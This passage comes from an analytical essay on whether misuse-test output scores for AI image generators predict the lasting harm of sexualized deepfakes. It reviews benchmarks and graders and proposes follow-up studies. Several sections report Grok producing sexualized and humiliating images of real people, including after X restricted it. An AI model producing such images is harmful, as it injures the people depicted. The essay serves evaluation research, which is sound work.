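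More modestly, the AI Incident Database could make its optional note on later developments compulsory, say after one year. For Pikesville, an editor checking in January 2025 would have found the lawsuit and the BBC's interviews with neighbors. For Sixth Ward, an editor checking in August 2026 would have found the charges, the girl's return and the new law. This might take an hour per entry, which is a lot for a small team with more than a thousand entries, but editors could start with those in which a private person was harmed.

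Such a check would still find mostly what courts, legislatures and school boards had done, because that is what reporters cover. To learn whether classmates still talk about a picture, someone would have to ask the person depicted, and she may not want a database's editors to contact her. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to leave out a victim's name when readers don't need it to understand the harm. Leaving out names protects victims but also makes them harder to find again. If an entry is easy to search and regularly updated, a future employer could learn about the fake from it. It would be safer for editors who want to follow up with victims to let them leave contact details privately, and to publish only what they agree to.

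## The argument that output scores cannot capture lasting harm

Better incident records could follow a harm for longer. A critic of misuse tests could argue that no such improvement is possible for output scores, because they cannot capture lasting harm, however carefully testers design them. The argument has four premises:

1. The lasting harm from an output depends on whom it depicts, who learns of it and how they respond.
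2. An output score depends only on the request and the response.
3. Two identical outputs, made for identical requests, therefore get the same score even if their lasting harm differs.
4. A score captures a harm only if it tracks it, so that a difference in the harm shows up as a difference in the score.

If all four are true, output scores do not capture lasting harm.

For example, a boy with a fake nude of a classmate might show it around the school bus, or show it to one friend who talks him into deleting it. The girl's next year could go very differently in these two cases, but the output would get the same score because the request and the response are the same.

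### The argument in symbols

Let x be the request, y the response, c the social setting and t the time since the model produced y. The setting includes the people who know the person depicted, what they learn about the output and how they treat her. The score is s(x, y), and H(x, y, c, t) is the harm she suffers at time t. If the last copy becomes unreachable at time T, the lasting harm is

L(x, y, c) = sum of H(x, y, c, t) over all t after T

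According to premise 1, the same output can cause different amounts of lasting harm in two settings:

L(x, y, c₁) ≠ L(x, y, c₂)

To track lasting harm case by case, a score would need some rule f that converts it into the harm:

L(x, y, c) = f(s(x, y)) for every c

But s(x, y) is the same number in both settings, and f can't give two different results for one number, so no such rule exists. This holds whether the score is a yes or no, a rating from 1 to 5, or the average of ten graders' ratings.

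Premise 1 needs a small qualification. A request can contain a name or a photo, so a grader may have some information about whom the output depicts. The argument still works as long as the grader lacks one relevant fact, and the grader never knows who will learn of the picture, because that happens after the test is over.

### Predicting average harm

Premise 4 is the weak point because it requires tracking every case, which is a very demanding standard. Two people can have the same blood pressure and only one of them may have a stroke. Doctors still measure blood pressure because people with high readings have more strokes on average.

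An output score could be useful in the same way. Suppose half of all prohibited fakes cause 12 months of lasting harm, while the other half and all harmless pictures cause none. A score that only separates prohibited from harmless pictures can't identify which prohibited ones will hurt someone, but it does separate a group that averages six months of harm from one that averages zero.

Statisticians divide the variation in harm into two parts:

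variation in L = variation between scores + average variation within a score

The argument proves only that outputs with the same score differ somewhat in lasting harm. In the example, if half of the pictures are prohibited, the total variance in harm is 27, of which 9 is between scores and 18 is within them. The score therefore accounts for a third of the variance, which is far from perfect but much better than no information.

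The argument therefore shows only that output scores cannot track lasting harm case by case. Whether they predict average lasting harm is an empirical question. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems with AI evaluations, distinguishes content validity (whether a test covers the relevant tasks) from predictive validity (whether its scores support claims about later behavior). A misuse test could cover every kind of prohibited image even if no one has shown that its scores predict what happens to people.

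Medical researchers have long had to decide when one measure can stand in for another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a drug trial can use a substitute measure only if it predicts the outcome doctors care about in the relevant patients. Kaur lists three conditions for drawing conclusions from a safety test: it must use enough requests, the requests must resemble real use, and the results must generalize beyond the ones tested. A test that met all three would predict how often a model gives harmful responses in use. To predict lasting harm, researchers would also have to show how those responses affect people's lives.

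### Have researchers checked?

*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence. It collected 791 measures from 257 papers that proposed ways to assess whether AI systems follow ethical principles such as fairness and privacy. About 57% of the measures assessed the model and 43% assessed its output, with some overlap, while 25% assessed how users interact with the output.

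They found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of a single component, such as a model or its output, to a harm that users experienced. Of the 231 measures related to harm between people, none addressed technology-facilitated violence, the category that best fits sexualized deepfakes. Most measures also described a single moment. Only a few papers, which tracked energy use or carbon emissions, discussed long-term monitoring.

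Rismani and colleagues regard the HONEST score, for example, which is the share of a model's sentence completions that contain hurtful language, as a measure of a hazard. They object only when people interpret such a number as a measure of harm.

Their review is also somewhat dated. The database searches covered papers published from January 2017 to August 2023, and the collection closed in February 2024, before most of today's image generators existed. The review included only peer-reviewed measures tied to ethical principles, so it could have missed misuse tests that researchers described in other terms. It found no study connecting scores to experienced harm, but hardly anyone had looked for a connection, so this doesn't show that the connection is weak.

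Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. Yu and colleagues note that evaluators can't assume halving a toxicity score halves people's exposure to harm, because few benchmark designers have compared their scores with real outcomes.

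Other studies suggest that the scores are flawed even as measures of model behavior. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often ranked the models differently. Such disagreement limits how well two benchmarks can both predict the same harm, because two scores that each had a correlation of 0.9 with some harm would have a correlation of at least 0.62 with each other. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined HarmBench and found that several underlying traits predicted models' responses far better than a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. A model's overall refusal rate may therefore combine several tendencies that have different effects on people.

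The choice of grader also affects output scores. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight graders to the same outputs. The grader and the cutoff affected the attack success rate and, in one comparison, which model looked more robust.

These studies compare scores with other scores, with models' responses or with human judgments of those responses. No published study seems to have compared a model's scores with what later happened to people depicted in its outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behavior, and lasting harm is even less directly related to benchmark performance. The lack of evidence doesn't prove that scores can't predict lasting harm, but it would be wrong to assume that they predict it well.

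### If the model refuses

Defenders of output tests have a good reply to the argument. A refused request produces no artifact, so nobody can see it, save it or start a rumor about it. If y is a refusal, then

L(x, y, c) = 0 for every c

When a model refuses a request, its output causes no lasting harm, so a score that identifies the refusal measures the lasting harm from that output correctly. The argument therefore applies only when the model doesn't refuse.

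X's measures against Grok's sexualized images in January 2026 show how much difference refusals can make. X limited image generation to paying users and then blocked requests to Grok's public account for images of real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that about half of the images in its first sample, from around the New Year, showed people in minimal clothing. By January 13–14, the figure was below 10%. The total number of images had also fallen sharply, so the number showing people in minimal clothing fell even more steeply than their share.

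But these restrictions covered only one way of using Grok. AI Forensics found that Grok's app and website could still produce depictions of full nudity and sexual acts. A tester who sent requests only to the public account would have seen a large improvement and missed what the app and website still produced.

Zero failures in a test also isn't the same as zero failures in use. Kaur calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose testers send 520 requests and get no prohibited response. To decide between a failure rate of 1% and one of 0.5%, they can compare how likely that result is under each:

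(0.99 / 0.995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.07

The clean result is about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at the higher rate, which is fairly strong evidence for the lower one. For failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the same calculation gives 0.77, which is hardly any evidence. Yet a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 prohibited images for every million requests. Small tests can therefore rule out frequent failures but not rare ones, and a single image can cause lasting harm.

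### Severity weights and context

Testers can weight each prohibited output by its severity, so that a fake nude of a real person counts for more than a rude joke. The grader in OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) sorts responses into four levels based on how bad the harm could be and how likely it is.

Weights like these probably make a score a better predictor of average harm. They don't affect the formal argument, however, because a weight calculated from the request and the response leaves out the same facts as the original score. *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, explicitly gives requests with the same intent the same severity rating, which a language model assigns on a scale from 0 to 10. This saves work and keeps the ratings consistent, but every request for a fake nude of a classmate would get the same rating, even if the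 harm would differ from one school to another.

Graders can also consider what people might do with an image. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 image generators with 669 requests for pictures whose function could make them harmful, such as fabricated evidence or fake official notices. The generators refused only 2.45% of the requests on average. Five existing safety detectors caught between 1.6% and 44% of a sample of the harmful images, because they look mostly for overtly harmful content. A method that checked separately for each harmful function caught 90.8% and flagged none of 200 harmless pictures.

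This is a large improvement in recognizing what a picture is for. But Zhu and colleagues' graders received only the request, the image and labels for the type of harm. They could recognize that a fabricated confession would be useful for ruining someone's reputation, but they couldn't tell whether anybody would believe it.

Giving the grader information about the people involved is a more serious challenge to the argument, because the score becomes s(x, y, c) and premise 2 is false. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested this with health and financial advice from three language models. Another model rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, either for a generic user or for a user whose profile it received. For highly vulnerable users, the same answers scored about 5 ("safe") without the profile and about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with it. Adding realistic personal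 details to the user's question improved the advice but did not close the gap between the two ratings.

The experiment shows that a grader's verdict can depend heavily on context, but it doesn't show that the verdict given with context is correct. Kempermann and colleagues did not formally check the ratings against human experts or find out what happened to anyone who followed the advice. They also studied risks to users, who take part in the conversation, while the person depicted in a deepfake usually does not. A boy who uploads a girl's photo to make one has no reason to mention that she changed schools last month because of bullying.

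Before release, nobody knows the real settings in which people will use a model, so testers would have to invent some. They could describe a range of schools and workplaces, estimate how common each is, and average the results:

expected score = sum of P(c) × s(x, y, c) over all c

In some cases, the type of use gives enough information. *HALF* (2025), a method for testing language models for unfairness, gives severe, moderate and mild uses weights of 3, 2 and 1. It would move a translation system up to "severe" if people were going to use it for asylum applications. Developers could similarly give more weight to failures in an app popular with schoolchildren. The result would be a forecast of average harm that researchers could eventually check for accuracy, which is an advantage over a score that nobody has connected to harm.

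### If another tool would make the same image

Someone who can't get a picture from one model may get it from another. If so, a better refusal rate may do little for the person depicted. How much a refusal prevents depends on q, the share of refused users who get an equivalent picture elsewhere:

lasting harm prevented = (1 − q) × lasting harm if the model complies

If q is 80%, a refusal prevents only a fifth of the harm. If q is 100%, it prevents none, so even a perfect refusal score would not be evidence that anyone is safer.

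There is some evidence that determined users find alternatives. In spring 2025, the US House passed the Take It Down Act, and MrDeepfakes, a large site for sexualized deepfakes, shut down a week later. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* compared activity on three other sites with the level expected from similar sections of the same sites. One forum's deepfake section had about 737 more posts a week than expected, and a 4chan board for "adult requests" had about 3,294 more. In a sample of 1,000 threads from that board, 86.1% asked for a sexualized deepfake, often of a girlfriend, coworker or classmate.

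The researchers can't attribute all of this to the closure or the law. Activity on the forum started rising before either, possibly because of a British law. The study also looks at places where people share and request deepfakes, and their users may be far more persistent than a boy trying out an app or some of the perpetrators Flynn and colleagues interviewed.

The Grok episode suggests that convenience matters a lot. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before the surge and more than 4.4 million in the following nine days. Other tools for undressing people in photos already existed. According to TechSpot, one study counted about 6,700 sexualized images an hour from Grok, compared with an average of 79 from the other leading sites combined. Most of these users seem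 unlikely to have gone to one of those sites otherwise, so q was probably well below 100% for them.

The objection also assumes that an image does the same harm wherever it comes from. Grok posted its pictures publicly on X, while most other tools give them only to the person who asked. An identical picture made elsewhere might have reached fewer people.

### If the community is to blame

Developers can reasonably object that they don't control how people react. A company that makes an image generator doesn't decide whether pupils mock a girl or whether her school expels her. If one principal handles a case well and another handles it badly, it seems unfair for that to change the developer's score.

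This objection is a good reason not to hold a developer responsible for every consequence, but it doesn't make output scores better measures of lasting harm. If anything, it supports premise 1, since it accepts that the outcome depends on the community. A developer who makes this objection should describe the score as a measure of a hazard and not suggest that a lower score means proportionally less suffering.

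Developers also influence more of the setting than the objection implies. They decide whether a product posts images publicly, whether it accepts photos of real people and whether children can use it. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children. Most harms occurred alongside misuse or failures of deployment and governance, rather than defects in a model, which seems to support the developers. But in one case the researchers discuss in detail, pupils in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app in 2023 to make fake nudes of female classmates from ordinary photos. The girls had never used the app, so protections for its users couldn't help them. The researchers conclude that the decisive control was over what the app would produce.

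The counts are less reliable than this example. Coders agreed only moderately on which failure to assign to an incident, so the researchers treat those results as provisional. Of the 1,331 incidents, 1,143 came from the OECD's automated monitor, which tends to record one case several times, although they tried to remove duplicates.

It seems fair to expect developers to plan for common reactions, since anyone can foresee that a fake nude of a pupil may spread around a school. But developers can't foresee that a particular principal will dismiss the complaints, so they are mainly responsible for the average harm an output causes in ordinary circumstances. An output score has some chance of predicting that average harm.

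### Four difficult cases

Each side of the debate has trouble with some kinds of abuse. The scores in the cases below are what a typical test would probably give.

| Case | Output score | Lasting harm |
|---|---|---|
| Crude fake nude that the whole school hears about | Violation, but a low score if the grader rates quality | Possibly years |
| Humiliating image without nudity | Often no violation | Possibly severe, depending on whom it depicts |
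| Convincing fake nude that its maker never shares | Violation, with a high score for quality | Little or none |
| Threat to release a fake that doesn't exist | None, because there is no output | Lasts as long as the fear does |

The crude fake of Tarran Frost is a problem mainly for graders that reward realism, which would have given it a very low score. A yes-or-no grader would do better here because it would count the picture as a fake nude of a real person, whatever its quality.

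The same problem can affect tests of defenses. Some programs add invisible noise to a photo before its owner posts it, so that later attempts to digitally undress the person in it fail. *BODYBENCH* (2026) criticizes earlier evaluations of these programs for measuring how much the pixels changed. An edit disrupted by the noise could differ from a clean one in thousands of pixels and still show a recognizable person without clothes. The new benchmark is much more relevant because it tests the defenses against actual attempts to undress people, but it still evaluates the pictures and not their effects.

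Images without nudity are harder for any grader to judge. Indicator reports that Grok complied with a request to put a swastika bikini on a photo of a Holocaust survivor. The cruelty depends largely on who she is, and a grader might not know that unless the request mentioned it. Conger and colleagues found that Grok would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits even after X tightened its rules. Better context could solve some of these cases, but it would help much less with a picture of a boy in wet trousers, which looks like a harmless joke to anyone who doesn't know that he had an accident in class last week.

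If nobody but the user ever sees a convincing fake, its score overstates the harm it causes. The developer is still right to count it as a failure, because neither the developer nor the person depicted can know, when the model returns the picture, whether the user will share it. The user may also have wronged that person even if no harm follows, and the argument about lasting harm does not apply to that wrong.

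The critic's argument is clearest when someone threatens a person with a fake picture that doesn't exist, because a tester has nothing to score. Output tests still have some relevance to such threats. If every widely available tool refused to make these pictures, fewer people would believe a threat like the one that frightened Zara, from Flynn and colleagues' interviews. But that would require low violation rates across many products, and one model's score is little evidence of that.

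### A better score with more lasting harm

The argument also means, in practice, that the model with the better score could cause more lasting harm. For example, two hypothetical models might each receive 100,000 requests for sexualized pictures of real people. Model A is part of a social network and posts each picture publicly under the original photo, where friends of the person depicted are likely to see it. Model B is a private app that shows its pictures only to the user. Lasting harm here means the number of months that people treat the person depicted worse after the last copy is gone.

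| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Violation rate | 1% | 3% |
| Prohibited pictures | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Share that people who know her learn about | 60% | 5% |
| Pictures that they learn about | 600 | 150 |
| Average lasting harm from each of these | 4 months | 4 months |
| Total lasting harm | 2,400 months | 600 months |

Model A has a third of Model B's violation rate but causes four times as much lasting harm. If lasting harm is what matters, a buyer who compared only violation rates would choose the wrong model.

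The result depends mostly on the 60% and the 5%, which are guesses. Nobody appears to have measured how often people learn about a fake of someone they know, for either kind of product. With everything else unchanged, Model A is worse as long as the share of its pictures that become known is more than three times Model B's. The two would be equal if Model B's share rose to 20% or Model A's fell to 15%. A difference of more than threefold between public replies and a private app is plausible but not certain, because strangers may be the only people who notice many public posts, and users of the private app may send the pictures to a class group chat themselves.

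The two models are unlikely to receive equal numbers of requests, and the difference would probably make Model A look even worse, since a popular social network can attract far more users than a separate app. The assumption of an equal four-month average is harder to judge. A public post may embarrass someone more because everyone knows that everyone saw it, but people may also realize sooner that it is fake and defend her. The example also assumes that the violation rates are comparable, which they may not be if the two companies used different graders.

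Yu and colleagues provide a published parallel, using real models but estimated exposure. They tested how well three models answered American teenagers in mental-health scenarios and multiplied the shortcomings by estimates of severity and use. In scenarios about suicide attempts, a model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic each gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. OpenAI's had about 14 times the estimated burden of potential harm, mainly because many more teenagers used it. A Google model did better, with 9.7% inadequate answers, but had about seven times the burden of Anthropic's. (The number of conversations listed for Google's model is nearly twice what its market share implies, but correcting this would still leave its burden more than three times Anthropic's.)

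The study by Yu and colleagues shows that differences in use can easily outweigh differences in scores. They make clear that their figures do not count teenagers who came to harm, and the study concerns advice to users rather than pictures of other people.

The argument against output scores is weakest when a developer compares two versions of a model in the same product, because a reversal like this is much less likely. The number of requests, the users and the way pictures spread would probably stay about the same, so reducing the violation rate from 3% to 1% should reduce lasting harm too, unless the new version's remaining failures are much more damaging.

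## Studies and tests that could measure lasting harm

Researchers can confirm that a lower violation rate means less lasting harm only by studying people after the pictures are deleted. They could do this in four main ways, which differ in cost and in the carriers they can measure.

| Method | Carriers it can measure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment with a delayed follow-up | Beliefs; rumor and social knowledge only if participants know one another | Paying thousands of participants |
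| Repeated surveys of people depicted and their peers | All four, though copies only if someone knows of them | Recruiting and supporting people in distress |
| Field study in schools | Rumor, social knowledge and beliefs | Getting dozens of schools to take part |
| Simulation of a rumor | Rumor, and in principle social knowledge | Collecting the real data it needs |

### Experiments with a delayed follow-up

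Research on AI persuasion shows that long follow-ups are feasible. Participants state an opinion, chat with an AI system that tries to change it, and state their opinion again right afterwards and weeks or months later. In an influential early example, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss them with GPT-4 Turbo. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later. (The study's data archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), has included a correction file since September 2026, and its abstract now gives 2,044 participants in the main analyses.)

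In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recontacted British participants a month after GPT-4o had tried to change their minds about a political issue. Between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained.

The longest follow-up so far is in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated their agreement with British policy proposals from 0 to 100. Right after a conversation with an AI system, their ratings had moved 12.9 points more than those of a control group. Five to ten months later, the difference was 1.9 points. The fraction of an effect that is left at a later time is its retained share:

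retained share = effect at follow-up / immediate effect

Here the share was about 14%. The 95% confidence interval for the 1.9 points runs from 0.4 to 3.3, so the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 26%. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. They had not preregistered the follow-up (published a plan for it in advance), but about 69% of the original participants answered it, a good return rate after so long.

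Early measurements are a poor guide to later ones. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment with 400 people on their willingness to accept that they might be wrong. The effect of talking to an AI system had not faded after 14 days. In the political experiments, most of the effect was gone after a month, but the rest seems to have faded more slowly. If 61% of the remaining effect had disappeared every month, about 1% would have been left after five months and practically nothing after ten. These studies used different models and questions, so their results don't form a single curve, but they suggest that researchers have to wait three months to find out how much harm remains at that point.

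Follow-ups are also fairly cheap. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour in the 2026 study. At that rate, a five-minute survey of 3,000 people costs about £3,000 in payments to participants.

None of these experiments involved a victim, and the effect of a fake about a person may fade faster or slower than the effect of an argument about a policy. An average can also hide large changes in a few people's opinions. If a fake lowers a class's opinion of a girl by two points on average, all 30 pupils may think two points less of her, or three may think 20 points less of her and the other 27 may not change their opinion. The second case could be much worse for her, so researchers should report how many people changed their opinion a lot as well as the average.

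### Surveys of people depicted and their peers

To measure what happens to people depicted in fakes, researchers have to interview them more than once, because opinion experiments measure what others think. They could hold the first interview within weeks of a fake appearing and repeat it after three, six and twelve months. The questions could cover sleep, attendance at school or work, places the person avoids, whether anyone has mentioned the fake lately and whether she knows of any surviving copies. Friends or classmates could also report what they have heard and believe, but only if she agrees.

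Of the four methods, only this one could show when someone recovers and which carrier is still active at that point. It would also need a comparison group, such as people who were bullied over the same period but not with a fake picture. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the effects of bullying for those of the picture.

Dropout can seriously distort the results. Suppose 40 of 100 people depicted are still struggling after a year. If 80% of those who have recovered answer the last survey, but only half of those who are struggling do, researchers will hear from 48 recovered people and 20 who are struggling. They would conclude that 29% are still struggling when the true figure is 40%. If recovered people are instead less likely to answer, because they prefer not to be reminded, the survey would overestimate the share still struggling.

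Repeated questioning can also affect the answers. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes a study that tested the same people over four weeks. After using an AI system in a session, participants became worse each week at judging further items without it, perhaps partly because of mental fatigue. For people depicted in fakes, the greater danger is that every survey reminds them of the fake. Researchers could reduce this by letting participants choose how often to answer, and should have a counselor available. The counselor and the months of recruiting through schools and victim-support services would probably cost more than the surveys.

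### Asking pupils what they have heard and seen

Researchers could also use the survey questions suggested earlier for one class in a field study of whole schools. They would count the pupils who had heard of a fake without seeing it, which would show how far knowledge of the fake spreads beyond those who saw the file.

A safer version would use a harmless fake. With a head teacher's consent, researchers could release a generated clip of her doing a backflip, delete it after an hour and ask pupils a week later what they had seen, heard and passed on. Pupils would probably talk about a backflip differently from a nude picture of a classmate, but the study would measure how often they told others about the clip, with little risk to anyone.

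Field studies need many schools because pupils in one school hear the same rumors and so tend to give similar answers. If researchers question m pupils in each school, and ρ is the correlation between answers within a school, the effective sample size is

effective sample = all pupils / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 40 schools, 100 pupils in each and a correlation of 0.05 between pupils in the same school, the 4,000 pupils provide about as much information as 670 pupils chosen independently. Doubling the number of schools would help far more than questioning twice as many pupils in each. Most of the cost would therefore go into recruiting schools and getting consent from parents.

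### Simulated rumors

Researchers can simulate how a claim spreads through thousands of schools in an afternoon. They give each simulated pupil a set of friends, set how likely pupils are to pass the claim on, and count how many hear it. They can also compare responses, such as removing a picture after one hour or after two days, without exposing anyone to the picture.

But the results depend on assumptions that only real data can justify. Suppose researchers ask 50 pupils how many people they told about a rumor. The average is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.6. In the earlier example of a school where 20 pupils saw the picture, that range gives between 59 and 185 pupils who know after three rounds. Researchers also could not tell from the survey whether the rumor would die out by itself.

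Researchers should fit a simulation to data from some schools and check its predictions in others, because the results of an unchecked simulation would mostly reflect its designer's existing beliefs about gossip. A simulation that passed this check would be useful for choosing between responses.

### Proposals for broader evaluation

Several groups have proposed evaluations that go beyond a model's output. Most focus on the model's users, but a person depicted in a fake has often never used the model that made it.

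*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) calls a system's immediate output a first-order effect and the longer-term results of its use second-order effects. It argues that benchmarks measure only first-order effects. It recommends field tests in which hundreds or thousands of people use a system in several sessions over days or weeks and report what they do afterwards. Evaluators would also consult the groups a system is most likely to harm. People depicted in fakes would then have a say in what to test, but the field tests would collect data only from users.

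NIST has tried a small version of this in its ARIA program. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with seven applications from five organizations. Testers used them to learn about a TV series without spoilers, plan a meal or plan a trip. The spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information. NIST's full report (2025) covers 508 expert-annotated dialogues and the questionnaires testers completed after each task. One question was how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. That question measures intentions, and only people who had used the application answered it.

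ARIA's future is unclear. NIST's *AI Evaluations* announced a challenge to develop measures of societal impact from the pilot's data, but the program's resource page, NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, lists only material about the pilot. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, a NIST official said that one number is often not enough to describe how a system performs. Slides from NIST (2026) present ARIA as help for organizations that test their own systems, and include a plan to delete references to misinformation from the agency's AI risk framework. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), NIST's newest program scores models on data they have not seen, starting with image analysis. This work is useful, but it returns to scoring outputs.

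In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 809 measures in 48,540 conversations of six turns each. Another model played the user, either a teenager or an adult, and a third judged the transcript. The models showed the desired behaviors in 68.7% of the relevant evaluations but avoided the harmful ones in only 53.1%. In a sample that outside experts reviewed, the majority agreed with the judge 83.3% of the time. The benchmark could catch a chatbot that gradually encourages a teenager to depend on it, which a test of single responses would miss. But it scores the models' outputs in conversations with simulated users, so it cannot measure harm to real people, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot know the long-term consequences of the behaviors they score. It also considers only possible effects on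 users, not on other people.

People who never used a model do appear in work from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 86 publications on how generative AI could harm the information environment. Only nine claimed to measure an impact, all with one-off laboratory experiments. At a workshop, 16 participants then discussed how to measure several feared outcomes, including intimate fakes made without consent. They agreed on four questions that any study should answer:

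- How will it detect that AI made the content?
- What is the baseline?
- Is the setting controlled or sprawling?
- What else could explain the change?

A school does fairly well on the third question because it has a fixed list of pupils and researchers can question most of them. It does badly on the second because nobody measures how pupils treat a girl before the fake appears. An annual survey of friendship and bullying, which some schools could run anyway, would provide that baseline.

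In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) make the strongest case for studying people other than users. Their organization, Eticas, audits AI systems that governments and hospitals use to make decisions about people. One system estimated which of 3.9 million Latin American children were at risk, and none of the children had used it themselves. Its developers reported a score of 0.94 for how well it ranked children by risk. But at the threshold that triggered alerts, it missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities separated from their families.

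The developers had also trained it to predict those separations because they were the easiest target to predict, not because they most closely matched violations of children's rights. Designers of a misuse test make a similar choice if they count prohibited pictures because pictures are easy to count. Galdon Clavell and Magaard recommend measuring what happens to people, which in principle includes a person depicted. But their method works best when an authority keeps a record of everyone it has scored, and a company that runs an undressing app has no comparable list of the people in its pictures.

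### A study with a consenting actor

A controlled experiment could measure how a fake affects its target's reputation after the file is deleted, which none of these proposals measures. An actor agrees to be the target and to appear under her own name, so that participants judge a real person rather than a character. All participants first watch a genuine video of her talking about her work. The fake is a generated clip in which she seems to admit keeping money that colleagues had collected for a sick co-worker.

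The researchers randomly assign participants to one of five groups. The control group sees only the genuine video. A second group also reads the accusation but sees no fake. The other three groups see the fake on the study's website. For one of them it stays online, for another it disappears after an hour without explanation, and for the last it disappears and a message explains that it was fake. Everyone rates the actor's trustworthiness from 0 to 100 after one day, one week and three months. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

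| Group | One day | One week | Three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine video only | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Written accusation | 62 | 65 | 69 |
| Fake, still online | 52 | 57 | 64 |
| Fake, withdrawn | 53 | 59 | 66 |
| Fake, withdrawn and corrected | 63 | 66 | 68 |

The withdrawn fake lowers the actor's score by 17 points after one day and by four after three months, so 24% of the damage remains even though nobody can watch the clip any more. The accusation alone lowers her score by one point at three months, so the clip itself accounts for the other three. Removal helps, because the damage would be six points if the fake stayed online. The correction halves the remaining damage, giving a residual share of 50%.

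Small differences like these require large groups. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 15.7 × (standard deviation / difference)²

If ratings have a standard deviation of 20, detecting the four-point damage takes about 390 people per group, and detecting the two-point benefit of removal takes about 1,570. If 70% of participants return after three months, the researchers would need to recruit about 2,800 people in total for the first comparison and 11,200 for the second. Paying each participant £12 an hour for half an hour would cost at most about £17,000 for the first comparison and £67,000 for the second. The larger version is ambitious, but Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study had almost 7,000 participants.

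Two additions would make the results more convincing. The early surveys may prolong the fake's effect by reminding people of it, so some participants in each group should answer only after three months. Participants could also decide how much of a £1 bonus to share with the actor, because a rating costs them nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues offered a similar choice in their experiment on charity, where AI persuasion immediately raised donations by 21 pence per person. About four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect.

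Studies of strangers who answer alone at home can show how beliefs last, but not much about rumor or social knowledge. To study those, researchers could recruit existing groups, such as choirs or sports clubs, and have the actor attend for a few weeks first. All the groups would then see the same fake clip and the same correction, but only half would learn that everyone else had seen the clip. If those groups treated her worse than the others did three months later, social knowledge would be the likely reason.

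### Would output scores predict the damage?

To test whether output scores predict lasting harm, researchers could make 60 clips of twelve consenting actors, ranging from harmless edits to damaging false confessions. They would need more than one clip because a single fake can't show whether harm varies with the score. Standard graders would score each clip before anyone else sees it, and about 150 people would rate the actor in each clip three months after its removal. The researchers would then compare the graders' scores with the damage measured by these ratings.

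A correlation of 0.6 would support the use of output tests. With 60 clips, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.41 to 0.74, and the scores would account for 36% of the variation in damage. A correlation of 0.1, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.35, would suggest that the scores were weak predictors at best. Even scores that tracked the damage perfectly would have a correlation below 1 in this study, because 150 ratings per clip measure the damage only approximately.

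A high correlation could be misleading if it came only from the obvious difference between harmless and prohibited clips. The scores should also predict which prohibited clips do more damage, and they should work for actors and audiences that were not used to set up the prediction. They should do better than predictions based only on the type of content, such as assuming that every false confession does equal damage. If output scores met these conditions in several studies, a developer could reasonably treat a lower score as evidence that lasting damage to reputations would be lower.

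Even then, the score would predict only the damage per viewer. A rough estimate for a whole product is

lasting damage = prohibited pictures × people who learn of each × lasting damage per person

Misuse tests and usage figures can provide the first number, field studies and simulations the second, and experiments like this one the third. The formula is crude, because a girl may be hurt more or less when the tenth classmate hears of a picture than when the first does, but it shows which studies would measure what a violation rate leaves out.

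### Ethical limits

The actor study has to deceive people about a real woman, possibly for three months. If the researchers reveal the truth earlier, they can no longer measure how long an uncorrected belief lasts. If they warn everyone beforehand that some videos may be fake, they will probably weaken the effect, as Clark and Lewandowsky found with generic warnings. Telling everyone the truth at the end may not fully repair her reputation, which is the problem the study investigates. She should therefore approve every clip, understand that some damage could remain, and be free to stop the study at any time.

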